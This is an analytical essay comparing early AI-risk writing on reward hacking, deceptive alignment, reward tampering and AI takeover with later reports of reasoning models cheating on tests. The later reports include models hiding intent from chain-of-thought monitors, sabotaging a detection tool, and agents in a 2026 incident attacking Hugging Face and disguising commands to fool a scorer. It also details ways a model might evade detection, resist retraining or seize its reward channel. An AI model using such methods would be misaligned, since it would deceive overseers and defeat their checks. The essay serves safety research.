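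Ngo's remedy for early mistakes in the reward was partly automatic. He wanted AI systems to evaluate one another and actively search for one another's failures, to help people find misbehavior on tasks that people could still supervise. His distrust of hard-coded rewards therefore didn't extend to all grading by machines.

A model may earn reward by exploiting a bug in its training environment. In a footnote, Ngo classifies this as a flaw in the reward function rather than in the environment, because an ideal reward function would penalize use of the bug. He makes an exception for reward tampering, in which the model changes the training setup itself, for example by hacking the computers it runs on. The later paper explains that almost any reward function would give the wrong reward to a model that could overwrite its own score and did so, so without the exception it would be uninformative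 to call a reward function flawed.

This distinction puts two kinds of cheating on coding tasks into different categories. A model that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs is exploiting a flawed reward, because the tests ran as intended and still rewarded the wrong program. A model that rewrites the test files so that everything passes is arguably tampering. The texts discuss neither case, but their definitions cover both and don't require a human grader. Ngo uses the phrase "test suites" once, in a list of things that a model with situational awareness would understand, but he means tests that people use to check whether a model is aligned, not tests of the code it writes.

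### From fooling supervisors to avoiding detection

Across versions, the researchers' account of deliberate reward hacking became less specific about people, while their account of the setup became more specific. In the August post, Ngo describes a model that follows instructions most of the time but disobeys when this would earn more reward and is "hard for humans to notice". The December 2022 version calls this deceptive reward hacking and still defines it in terms of flaws that "human supervisors won't notice". In later versions, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann call it situationally-aware reward hacking, in which the model behaves as intended most of the time and exploits flaws in the reward only where it predicts that "it won't be detected".

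The new definition doesn't specify who or what might do the detecting. It could be a person reading the model's work, a program that scans its code, or another AI system. This matters when a model cheats on a software test, because the test suite that gives the reward may be separate from whatever looks for cheating. The suite accepts the bad program every time, so a careful model has to predict whether some other check will find the cheating.

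The paper lists several ways in which a model might do this:

- exploiting the biases and blind spots of people or of learned reward models
- working out whether it is acting in the real world, in a simulation or on recorded data, and using this to judge which misbehavior would be penalized
- telling only those lies that tools for inspecting its internal computation can't expose
- giving respectable reasons for actions that it took for other reasons

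Some of these tricks depend on people, and the last works best on someone who reads explanations. Recognizing a simulation would be useful with any kind of grader. The researchers' example of an early form of this behavior also involves no human judge, at least as they describe it. Computer-simulated organisms evolved to recognize when they were being evaluated, stopped their unwanted behavior until the evaluation was over, and then resumed it.

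An endnote in the version with GPT-4 examples further lowers the requirements for hacking rewards in this way. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann write that a model only needs to detect that different parts of its training reward different behavior, and doesn't necessarily have to make plans or have far-reaching goals. Suppose that half of a model's programming tasks use tests it can read and the other half use hidden tests. Code that only returns the expected outputs earns full marks in the first half and nothing in the second. Training will then favor a model that can tell the halves apart and cheats only in the first, just as it would favor one that can tell a gullible reviewer from a careful one and deceives only the gullible one.

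They also argue that penalties can make the problem harder to see. A penalty discourages the misbehavior that supervisors catch, so the model learns which kinds go unnoticed. If a model has ten ways to cheat and supervisors catch seven, penalties may eventually remove those seven. The supervisors will then see no cheating, although the other three methods still earn reward. The same argument applies to automatic monitors if their results feed back into training. The researchers mention "code with potential vulnerabilities" among the outputs that would be hard to evaluate, since such code could pass every functional test and still be insecure.

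### Whether the narrower setup changed the argument

The focus on human feedback arguably affected only the presentation. The paper defines a reward function as misspecified to the extent that its rewards don't match its designer's preferences, and any grader can be wrong in this sense. The evidence also comes from several kinds of grader. In one case, an evolutionary algorithm designed an oscillator (a circuit meant to produce a regular signal) that made use of radio signals from nearby computers. Much of this evidence would have been irrelevant if the researchers had meant to argue only about human raters.

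The paper's second main argument, about goal misgeneralization, may apply even when the grader isn't flawed. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model performs competently in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that the paper describes, a simulated agent earned reward for opening boxes, and each box required a key. There were more boxes than keys in training, so it was always worth collecting another key. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent went on collecting keys it couldn't use. The reward was correct throughout, but in training it didn't distinguish an agent whose goal was to open boxes from one whose goal was to collect keys.

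Ngo, Chan and Mindermann give a reason why even a perfect check might produce a model with the wrong goals. This bears on a case Cotra didn't argue, in which honest and reward-seeking models score equally well because the check has no exploitable errors. It doesn't follow that the model would cheat on the check, and collecting useless keys is very different from seizing power. But this part of the argument would still apply if a company replaced its raters with accurate programs.

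The same is true of deceptive alignment, which means getting high reward to achieve some other long-term goal. Ngo suggests that a model might behave well so that people will deploy more copies of it, or so that training won't change its goals. A model trying to protect its goals would have the same reason to satisfy a test suite as to please a person.

He also describes a more speculative way for a model to protect its goals. In actor-critic training, the size of each adjustment depends on how far the value of an action, *Q*(*s*, *a*), differs from the value the critic expected in that situation, *V*(*s*). If the critic expects 6 points and an action is worth 8, the difference is 2, and training makes the action more likely. If the action is worth 6, the difference is zero and training has little to adjust. A model that understood this could choose actions for which

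*Q*(*s*, *a*) ≈ *V*(*s*)

and so keep training from changing it. The formula contains values but no information about who awarded the points. Ngo offers this as a possibility, not as something that any existing model did.

The narrower setup probably also changed the argument. According to the introduction to the 2024 version, human feedback rewards a model both for appearing harmless and for achieving useful results, and the tension between the two encourages models to "exploit human fallibility". A model that only writes code for a test suite doesn't face that tension, because the suite doesn't reward it for appearing harmless. It may still cheat, but for the simpler reason that the tests have gaps.

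Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expected a similar analysis to apply to several other training methods, including systems that plan with a learned reward function and systems that infer a reward by watching what people do. Most of the methods they listed use learned rewards, and none trains on programmed rewards alone. It is therefore also reasonable to read the paper as being about learned rewards, with programmed ones as a supplement.

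The change matters most for concealment. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that human feedback gives a power-seeking model an incentive to hide its power-seeking during training and testing, because people would penalize it if they saw it. A test suite that checks only whether code works does not detect or penalize power-seeking. A model trained only on such suites would have less reason to learn to hide it, and its developers might have a better chance of seeing the problem early. A model with long-term goals could still hide them to avoid retraining, but the incentive would come from those goals and not from the reward.

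On balance, the case that only the presentation changed is stronger for the claims about flawed rewards and wrongly learned goals, because the definitions are general and hard-coded rewards stayed in the endnote. The case is weaker for the claim that training teaches models to look good while behaving badly, which depends on graders that respond to appearances and is prominent in the 2024 version. The paper emphasizes the risk of models deceiving human raters, but its scope is broader.

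The March 2025 revision includes a case that has little to do with human approval, in which OpenAI's model o1 extracted hidden information from its test environment. This is closer to cheating on software tests than any of the hypothetical examples from 2022. The researchers added the case after the event, so it isn't a prediction, but it suggests that they saw exploiting software as part of the problem they had been describing.

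## Measured outcomes, sensors and human raters in other 2021–2022 risk writing

Cotra's 2022 essay and the paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann both include automated rewards but mostly describe models that fool people. Other writing on AI risk from 2021 and 2022 often placed the weak point in cameras, accounts or the equipment that delivers a score. The six works compared here are a selection of influential texts, not a representative sample. The comparison looks at what produces the reward, what the AI system exploits, and whether the failure requires a person to judge wrongly. One way to check the last point is to imagine a program grading the same evidence the person saw. If the program would also give a high reward, human judgment isn't essential to the failure.

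### Results, and the records of results

In 2021 Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2017 experiments with human feedback, published an informal story about how AI systems might end up in control. His 2019 essay *What failure looks like* had warned that AI would help people get what they can measure at the expense of what they want.

In Christiano's 2021 story, AI systems run factories, choose investments and design other AI systems. People soon can't tell whether a factory design is good, so they can no longer train systems to make designs that look good. Instead, "humans just evaluate these things by results". Investors watch their account balances, the military checks whether American cities survive simulated wars, and manufacturers see whether customers like the widgets.

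The early failures mostly involve false records. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, which produces an excellent quarterly report but no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because the drones can corrupt the communications that would have reported the loss.

People fix each of these problems. They impose a large penalty when they discover a fraud, use the corrected figures when someone corrects an audit, and check on the city by satellite. Models learn to avoid anything that a later investigation would expose, and for a long time life gets better by every measure people have. But machines come to build and deploy the sensors, and people can no longer tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI system. Finally the systems for detecting problems fail completely,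 and AI systems seize datacenters and replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever".

Christiano assumes the models keep trying to make things look good to "some kind of augmented human judgment", but the failure in his story doesn't require anyone to be gullible or biased. A program given the same false balance or corrupted camera feed would be just as wrong. The systems exploit the difference between the world and the records of it, which people couldn't fix by studying the records more carefully.

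Christiano didn't present this as the most likely future. He thought alignment would probably be easier than in the story and society would probably handle AI less competently. He also described a variant in which a model's goal depends only on the training data that reaches its own copy. Such a model could seize the machines it runs on instead of deceiving every camera.

### The guarded vault

In December 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, reduced the sensor problem to a single room. An AI system operates a vault full of complicated machinery to protect a diamond, and people watch the diamond through a camera. The system chooses its actions in four steps:

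1. A predictor takes recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
2. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good.
3. Another model learns to predict those judgments.
4. The system searches for actions that lead to highly rated footage, and carries them out.

People judge the footage because many of the action sequences are too complicated for them to follow. The search may find a sequence that stops a thief, but it may also find one that leaves a fake diamond on the pedestal or tampers with the camera. The researchers argue that some futures "look great on camera but are actually catastrophically bad".

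The reward comes from a model of human judgments, so it counts as human feedback under the definitions used so far. The failure, however, comes from what the camera leaves out. A person who sees a diamond on the pedestal and approves has described the footage correctly, and image-recognition software would have approved it too.

Christiano and colleagues consider installing more cameras, including cameras that watch one another, and asking people to pay closer attention. They think these precautions are sensible but don't want to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all. They also think it is unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

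Their preferred approach uses information already in the predictor. To predict the footage after someone tampers with the camera, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The researchers therefore want to train a "reporter", an additional part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer.

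A reporter could learn to do this in at least two ways. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's own information into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. If people correctly label 1,000 easy videos, both reporters match every label, so nothing obvious in training favors one over the other. If the system later tampers with the camera in a way nobody could see, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is there.

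Errors in the labels make this worse. Suppose people wrongly label 20 of the 1,000 videos because they always mistake a good glass copy for the diamond. The human simulator reproduces the mistake and matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 980. Christiano and colleagues note that training would then favor the simulator, but they set human mistakes aside for most of their argument because they are already worried about the case where both match the labels equally well.

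Cotra wrote the 2022 essay and co-wrote the vault report with two others, but the two pieces have nearly opposite emphases. The essay's argument rests on evaluators' mistakes, and she leaves the case of a tie undefended. In the vault report, the tie is the main problem. That problem also doesn't depend on people, since a reporter trained on labels from image-recognition software could learn to simulate that software.

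### A measurement that is never wrong

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, drop the assumption that the grading is flawed. In their thought experiment, a magic box always correctly shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, software reads the number, and an AI agent receives it as reward. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short version for general readers in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter stress that the danger doesn't come from "evil or foolish" operators who reward the wrong things.

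The trouble is that two explanations fit the agent's past rewards equally well. On the distal explanation, the reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal explanation, it equals the number the camera sees. These have always been the same number. Cohen goes through the rest of the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and it rests on six assumptions:

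1. A very advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person could. Someone who has to play one unfamiliar video game after another needs this ability to do well.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't consider the distal explanation far more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
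4. Testing the two explanations costs it relatively little.
5. If the agent has a wide enough range of actions, some plan would probably give it control of the world, and it is likely to find one.
6. It can probably beat less capable opponents, such as people, in any contest that is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will run a test. It might put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal explanation, and from then on the agent tries to maximize the number the camera records.

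The last two assumptions turn this into a catastrophe. The agent can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. Cohen's example is an agent that could raise its chance of getting maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. The agent would choose even this improvement of less than one in a million, because energy use matters to it only through its effect on reward. People would be competing with it for the energy they need to grow food.

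A rough calculation shows how much depends on the third and fourth assumptions. Let *p* be the probability that the agent gives the proximal explanation, *g* the extra reward per step it could get by exploiting that explanation, *n* the number of future steps it cares about, and *c* the reward it loses by running the test. The test is worth running if

*pgn* > *c*

With invented values of *p* = 0.01, *g* = 0.4 and *c* = 3, this holds once *n* is above 750. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would expect to gain 0.02, so it wouldn't bother. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave in the way he fears.

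He also makes an exception for chess programs. "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler explanation than one involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates a chessboard, and it's hard to see how a program could test the second explanation by moving pawns. If *p* is one in a billion, the possible gain over a million steps is only 0.0004. In a later forum comment, Cohen emphasizes that for agents in richer environments, the intended explanation could be quite a bit more plausible and the test might still be worth running.

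Cohen argues that putting paper in front of the camera during training, and pressing a button that tells the agent to ignore those rewards, would not rule out the proximal explanation. It could be amended to say that reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. Many such complications might eventually make the explanation too implausible to test, and he would like researchers to study that possibility. He has less hope for using other AI agents as overseers. If they also want to control their own rewards, the more advanced agent can offer them maximum reward forever in exchange for not interfering.

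The argument applies whether or not a human does the grading. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a camera might give reward when it detects a smile, and the agent might glue a photograph of a smiling person over the camera. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), an earlier paper by Cohen and Hutter, makes the point more explicitly. It describes an operator "manually evaluating" the agent, or a camera that "is automatically doing the same". In either case, the agent may find it best to take over "the keyboard or the camera".

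Still, tampering with reward, as Cohen's agent does, is different from passing a weak test. Everitt and Hutter (2019) had already formalized reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) calls such tampering wireheading and counts it as a special case of reward hacking. A better test suite wouldn't stop Cohen's agent, which interferes with a measurement that is already perfect. His argument therefore clearly covers automated reward, but it isn't a prediction that models will look for gaps in what a program checks.

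### Whether the agent would want the signal

All of this depends on an agent that chooses its actions to maximize reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner doubts that training produces such agents, and that doubt applies here too. The essay doesn't discuss Cohen and colleagues' paper, but it challenges their conclusion at several points.

Mathematical proofs show that some reinforcement learning methods eventually find the behavior with the highest reward, however strange it is. Turner replies that the proofs don't apply to real agents, because an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. He also argues that an agent needn't try to seize its reward. The trash-collecting robot in his example has a reason not to press its own reward button, because it can foresee that this would train it to press the button more and put away less trash.

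Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition, would seize control of its reward. He doesn't think this matters in practice, because he knows of no real training method that produces anything like AIXI in the limit.

When the interviewers on Hear This Idea raised Turner's objection, Cohen gave two main answers. First, an agent that keeps meeting new video games has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do, and it can interfere with whatever it observes. Second, he thought a system was very unlikely to get far more reward than any person without trying to. He would describe a program that "just wants to win at chess" as one that believes reward comes from winning. He prefers this wording because it shows how strong a built-in bias the program needs to hold that belief and never question it.

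Turner and Cohen disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly. Cohen's agent builds a model of how its actions lead to reward and uses that model to plan. Cohen's first answer is convincing for an agent that keeps seeing its reward as it works, but weaker for a language model, which can learn its task from written instructions. Cohen himself pointed out that ChatGPT users had no way to enter rewards as they went.

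### Approval

Cotra's September 2021 post is much more clearly about human raters. She supposes that "human evaluators give the model rewards based on how useful these actions seem". In her analogy, an eight-year-old is hiring an adult to run a company, and the applicants stand for three kinds of model. Saints really want to help. Sycophants do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Schemers have their own plans and behave well only to get the job.

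The child could ask candidates to explain their strategies, hire whoever makes decisions most like the child's own, or let each candidate run the company for a while and choose the one who "seemed to put the most dollars into your bank account". None of these tests reliably identifies a Saint. The trial period is an outcome-based test, so the problem in this story extends beyond persuasive talk.

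Cotra defines Sycophant models as ones that "very literally and single-mindedly pursue human approval", so human judgment is essential to the definition. Her examples depend on it less. Her financial adviser buys into Ponzi schemes to win approval, while Christiano's does so to raise an account balance. In another example, a biotechnology model gets approval for developing drugs and vaccines quickly, so it secretly releases pathogens that it already understands. If the vaccines work well, a program that measured their development time and effectiveness would reward the model too. Cotra adds that Sycophants may even edit "whatever cameras or sensors we use".

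Cotra's Schemer scenario depends even less on human judgment. She imagines another biotechnology model that designs better drugs whenever it improves its grasp of chemistry and physics. Training happens to give it the goal of understanding those subjects, because that goal is easier to find than the goal of winning approval. Later the model realizes that it is in training and that people would change its goal if they noticed it. It then behaves exactly as a Saint would until nobody can control it. The same thing could happen if laboratory measurements of each drug replaced human approval.

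In the comments, a reader asked whether Sycophants result from a flaw in what training rewards or from a model learning some other goal. Cotra said she had the first in mind, "assuming the model is trained with naive RL from human feedback". The same reader said that Christiano had written most explicitly about a world full of advanced Sycophants. Another reader considered using Sycophant and Schemer as names for the two failures in Christiano's 2019 essay. At least some readers in 2021 therefore saw falsified measurements and misplaced approval as the same problem.

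Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, includes an item on the systematic errors of human raters. A model can predict systematic errors, such as always mistaking the glass copy for the diamond, and plan around them, which it can't do with random errors, such as sometimes pressing the wrong button.

### Any judge, or none in particular

In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky (2022) assumes that developers train powerful systems by "black-box trial-and-error", without knowing how the resulting system works inside. Karnofsky writes only that human judges "may play a significant role" in this training, especially for fuzzy goals such as producing helpful scientific insights, so it could also use other graders.

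Karnofsky's argument about deception then uses himself as the human judge. He had argued on his blog that gender relations before agriculture seem to have been bad. He imagines that he was wrong, that a model gives him the correct answer with good evidence, and that he defensively marks the answer as bad. As in Cotra's argument, training then favors a model whose answers match the judge's beliefs over one that always answers honestly. In a footnote, Karnofsky says that developers would more likely train a reward model to imitate his judgments and use its output as the reward.

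Karnofsky also considers having a panel examine one answer in every hundred. If a successful deception earns one extra point and the panel always detects deception in the answers it examines, the penalty must be more than 99 points for deception to lose points on average. He objects that training would still reward answers that deceive the panel, which is much like Cotra's objection to better-informed evaluators. Both arguments would still apply if a test suite replaced the judge.

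Karnofsky's second argument, about unintended aims, is more general from the start. He expects such aims if developers train AI systems "by rewarding certain end results" and give them a lot of freedom in how they achieve those results. To illustrate how ambitious the results might become, he describes companies that use AI to outdo each other with more addictive snacks and better marketing. As in Ngo's description of deceptive alignment, a capable system with almost any ambitious aim, even making paperclips, would have a reason to perform well in training, whether or not the judge makes mistakes.

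Karnofsky also quotes the six premises of Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that are "still superficially attractive to deploy".
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
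5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

None of the premises specifies a training method or a source of reward. The third comes closest to involving human judgment, because a misaligned system has to look attractive to the people who decide whether to release it. But they make that decision after training, and they might rely only on benchmark scores.

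### How the works divide

| Work | What produces the reward | What the system exploits | Is a human misjudgment essential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2021 story | Measured results and sensor readings, which people later correct | False records and corrupted sensors | No |
| Christiano and colleagues | A model of people's ratings of predicted footage | What the camera doesn't show | No |
| Cohen and colleagues | Any signal, including a perfect measurement | The equipment that delivers the signal | No |
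| Cotra's 2021 post | Human evaluators | Their mistakes, and gaps in what they reward | For Sycophants, but not for Schemers |
| Karnofsky | Trial-and-error feedback, with a human judge as the example | The judge's mistakes | For deception as he describes it, but not for unintended aims |
| Carlsmith's six premises | Not specified | Not specified | No |

Three of the six works center on measurements or signals, one centers on approval, and two treat both or leave the grader unspecified. Yudkowsky's item would be a second on approval, but it is one entry in a list, not a scenario of its own. None of the six depends entirely on human misjudgment. The measurements these writers worried about were mostly profits, account balances and camera images, and none of the main examples includes a program that checks whether code is correct.

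Several of these six opinions are connected. Cotra co-wrote the vault report with Christiano, and its acknowledgments include Karnofsky. Karnofsky published Cotra's 2021 post on his blog, calls her and Carlsmith colleagues, and says his 2022 post is largely an attempt to make Cotra's longer essay more accessible. Cohen and colleagues argued instead from the mathematics of idealized agents, and their argument depends least on who or what does the grading.

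## How training and reward hacking since 2024 compare with the texts

Within three years of these forecasts, companies were training reasoning models with programs that check whether the models' work is correct. Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Several statements in the forecasts are specific enough to compare with how that training went, including the reward hacking that occurred.

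### What companies trained on

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, and programs computed all of the reward. They compared final answers in math with known answers, ran code on test cases, and checked that the model had separated its reasoning from its answer. On AIME, an American math competition, the share of problems that R1-Zero solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

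R1-Zero's rewards were fully automated, so its training falls outside human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT). But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages. DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples, then rewarded correct answers and keeping to one language. In the last stage, reward models trained on human preferences scored general requests, while programs still scored math and code. R1 was therefore trained with the mixture of rewards that Cotra expected.

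DeepSeek said it kept neural reward models out of the reasoning tasks because the model being trained may hack them when reinforcement learning runs at a large scale, and because retraining them takes extra computation and complicates the process. According to a later version of the report, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

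This seems to reverse the ranking common in 2022, which put human feedback above fully automated rewards, but the two rankings compare different graders. The programs that researchers distrusted in 2022 mostly measured something crude, such as the height of a block or the overlap in wording between two summaries, whereas DeepSeek's math checker compared the model's answer with the correct one. DeepSeek also had a different worry from Cotra. It feared that a hacked grader would spoil the training, while she feared that models would deceive their developers.

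DeepSeek's choice is consistent with the results of Gao and colleagues (2022) and the advice of Uesato and colleagues (2022). It reverses the older ranking only for tasks with an exact check, which test cases for code do not provide.

DeepSeek also tried a learned grader for individual steps and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts. The company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct, and it expected a learned step grader to encourage reward hacking. R1's reward for reasoning therefore depended almost entirely on results. Cotra had expected rewards to shift toward results after release, once people could no longer follow what the AI systems were doing. DeepSeek made that shift during the initial training, mainly because results were easier to check.

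OpenAI continued to use learned graders for personality while it also trained models on automatically tested code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. To encourage a "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had created a reward model, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. OpenAI then used some of the resulting answers to train further models, which also began mentioning these creatures.

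Cotra was right to expect a mixture. Her expectation that human feedback would be "especially important" is harder to score, because these accounts don't give the share of reward that came from people. Human preferences contributed nothing directly to R1-Zero's improvement in math, which suggests that she overestimated their importance for building ability. They mattered more when DeepSeek wanted an assistant that was pleasant to use.

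### Cheating during training

Training reinforces successful cheating. Cheating in a test after training is usually not reinforced, but it shows what the model has learned to do. The forecasters' argument needs evidence of cheating both during training and in later tests.

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model they were training on coding tasks with automatic tests found several ways to make the tests pass without solving the task. Two of these worked across all the training environments. Rogero reprints excerpts from OpenAI models' chains of thought in which the models call their own plans a "hack" or a way to "fudge" the check. This comes close to Cotra's idea of playing the training game, because the models evidently knew that they weren't doing the job. In 2022 she had written that models lacked the creativity and situational awareness for it.

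Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to check a stronger model for the two general exploits. GPT-4o caught 95% of them when it could read the stronger model's chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then made the monitor part of the reward, so that the stronger model lost points for reasoning about cheating. Under enough of this pressure, it kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann had argued that penalties from human supervisors teach a model which misbehavior goes unnoticed, and the same thing happened here with an automatic monitor.

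Blocking one exploit can also lead a model to try another. According to Rogero, when the developers of the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next blocked certain ways of fetching solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub, the model tried other commands that would get around the block. The developers also compared benchmark scores during training with and without a block on cheating. Rogero takes the comparison as some evidence that training strengthens successful cheating, although benchmark scores alone can't show what a model has learned to aim for.

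In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat on coding tasks could lead a model to behave worse in other ways. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either through invented documents or in its prompt, and then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its products. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts. In half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear aligned.

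In Anthropic's experiment, a model that gamed tests learned much more than a bad programming habit, even though no human judged its code. This shows that reward hacking can have wider effects, but because the researchers had given the model the idea of cheating, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them.

The mechanism may also differ from the one Cotra described. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its broader misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. It still earned reward through the same exploits, so practice at getting reward can't explain the difference. The broader misbehavior apparently depended on whether the model had reason to treat its cheating as wrong. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why this technique works, and that others have found gaps in it.

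### Cheating in tests

In June 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks. On HCAST, a larger and more varied set of tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%). The model could see the scoring code in RE-Bench, which METR thought might explain part of the difference. That would fit Cotra's premise that a model has to know where cheating would be rewarded.

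METR also varied the instructions for one task, and Rogero reproduces the results.

| What METR told the model | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| The original instructions only | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. With 20 attempts for each instruction, for example, a true rate of 80% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. More importantly, the model cheated in most attempts even when METR told it not to, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of what people wanted.

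Some cases involve a correct answer reached in an unintended way. In June 2026 the software company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. Rogero reports that, in the auditor's judgment, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful attempts. The code may have been good, and a more thorough test suite would have accepted it too. The benchmark's designers cared about how the model got the answer, but their grader checked only the result. Uesato and colleagues had found the same kind of gap between method and result in math.

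Other tests showed that models can use information about their own situation. In March 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers online, succeeding in two runs and failing in sixteen. Cotra had predicted that models would understand how people train and grade them, and this model identified its benchmark without being told. However, her main examples concern an evaluator's beliefs, whereas this model was looking for an answer key.

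The evidence is less clear on whether stronger models cheat more often, as Krakovna and colleagues expected in 2020. Rogero compares three studies. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, which uses tasks that no honest solution can pass, found the same pattern, except for Claude models. *SpecBench* found the opposite trend. The exploits did become more elaborate, so the forecast holds up better for how skillfully models cheat than for how often.

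A 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, one of Rogero's sources, also makes it harder to apply the word "knowingly" in the definition of the training game. Models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes in which they cheated, but Thaman thinks the rationales often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model that reasons this way knows what it is doing, but may not know that it is acting against the designers' intent.

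### Tampering with the record

The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), written by one of the outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found ways to communicate, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn more about an automated scorer so that they could fool it. They already had a general method for finding the answers without doing the tasks, but from what they had read about the test, they believed the scorer would also check the record of their work to make sure they had used the intended method. Cotra had at first assumed that the agents wanted to steal answer keys.

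Here the agents were responding to process-based reward, or at least to their belief that a program would inspect their steps. Ought and others had recommended judging the process partly because systems can corrupt measured results, but these agents tried to corrupt the record of the process too. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained commands that the agents had disguised as other commands. The investigators didn't see any agent succeed in changing its records afterwards, but they examined only one week of activity.

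Cotra's 2022 examples of security holes included editing logs meant for human evaluators, whereas the agents in 2026 were trying to deceive a program. The same techniques would have affected records that people read, and some of the investigators' own transcripts contained the disguised commands. Cotra writes that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but could easily have been sneaky if they had focused on fooling "human investigation rather than the automated scorer".

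The incident only partly matches another of her expectations. She had thought a company that caught a serious violation would correct the specific behavior and carry on, and that this would make the model more patient. According to Rogero, OpenAI found in early July that its models had been misusing an internal system for over two months. It revoked their access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training, much as she had predicted. But the models showed no patience, and within days they had found another way to communicate through the same system.

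### Whether models aim at the grader

As Turner argued in 2022, cheating doesn't prove that a model wants reward. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested this more directly in July 2026. As Rogero describes it, they trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and about what the grading algorithm would reward. When the two conflicted, the model strongly favored what the grader would reward, and did so more as training progressed.

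This is the best evidence so far that Cotra's argument about "human evaluators" could apply to any grader. The model gave more weight to what the algorithm would score highly than to what people wanted, which is hard to explain as a habit of pleasing people. But that preference in this setting isn't necessarily a lasting desire for reward, and it doesn't show that the model would try to seize control of the grader.

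Cotra's 2026 post describes Hugging Face agents that volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn something useful. A simple reward-seeker like Alex, which maximizes reward within its current episode, would have no obvious reason to do this. Earlier training may have rewarded cooperation, or the agents may have adopted the group's success as a goal. Either explanation would be compatible with Cotra's secondary argument that models with many different motives might resist human control.

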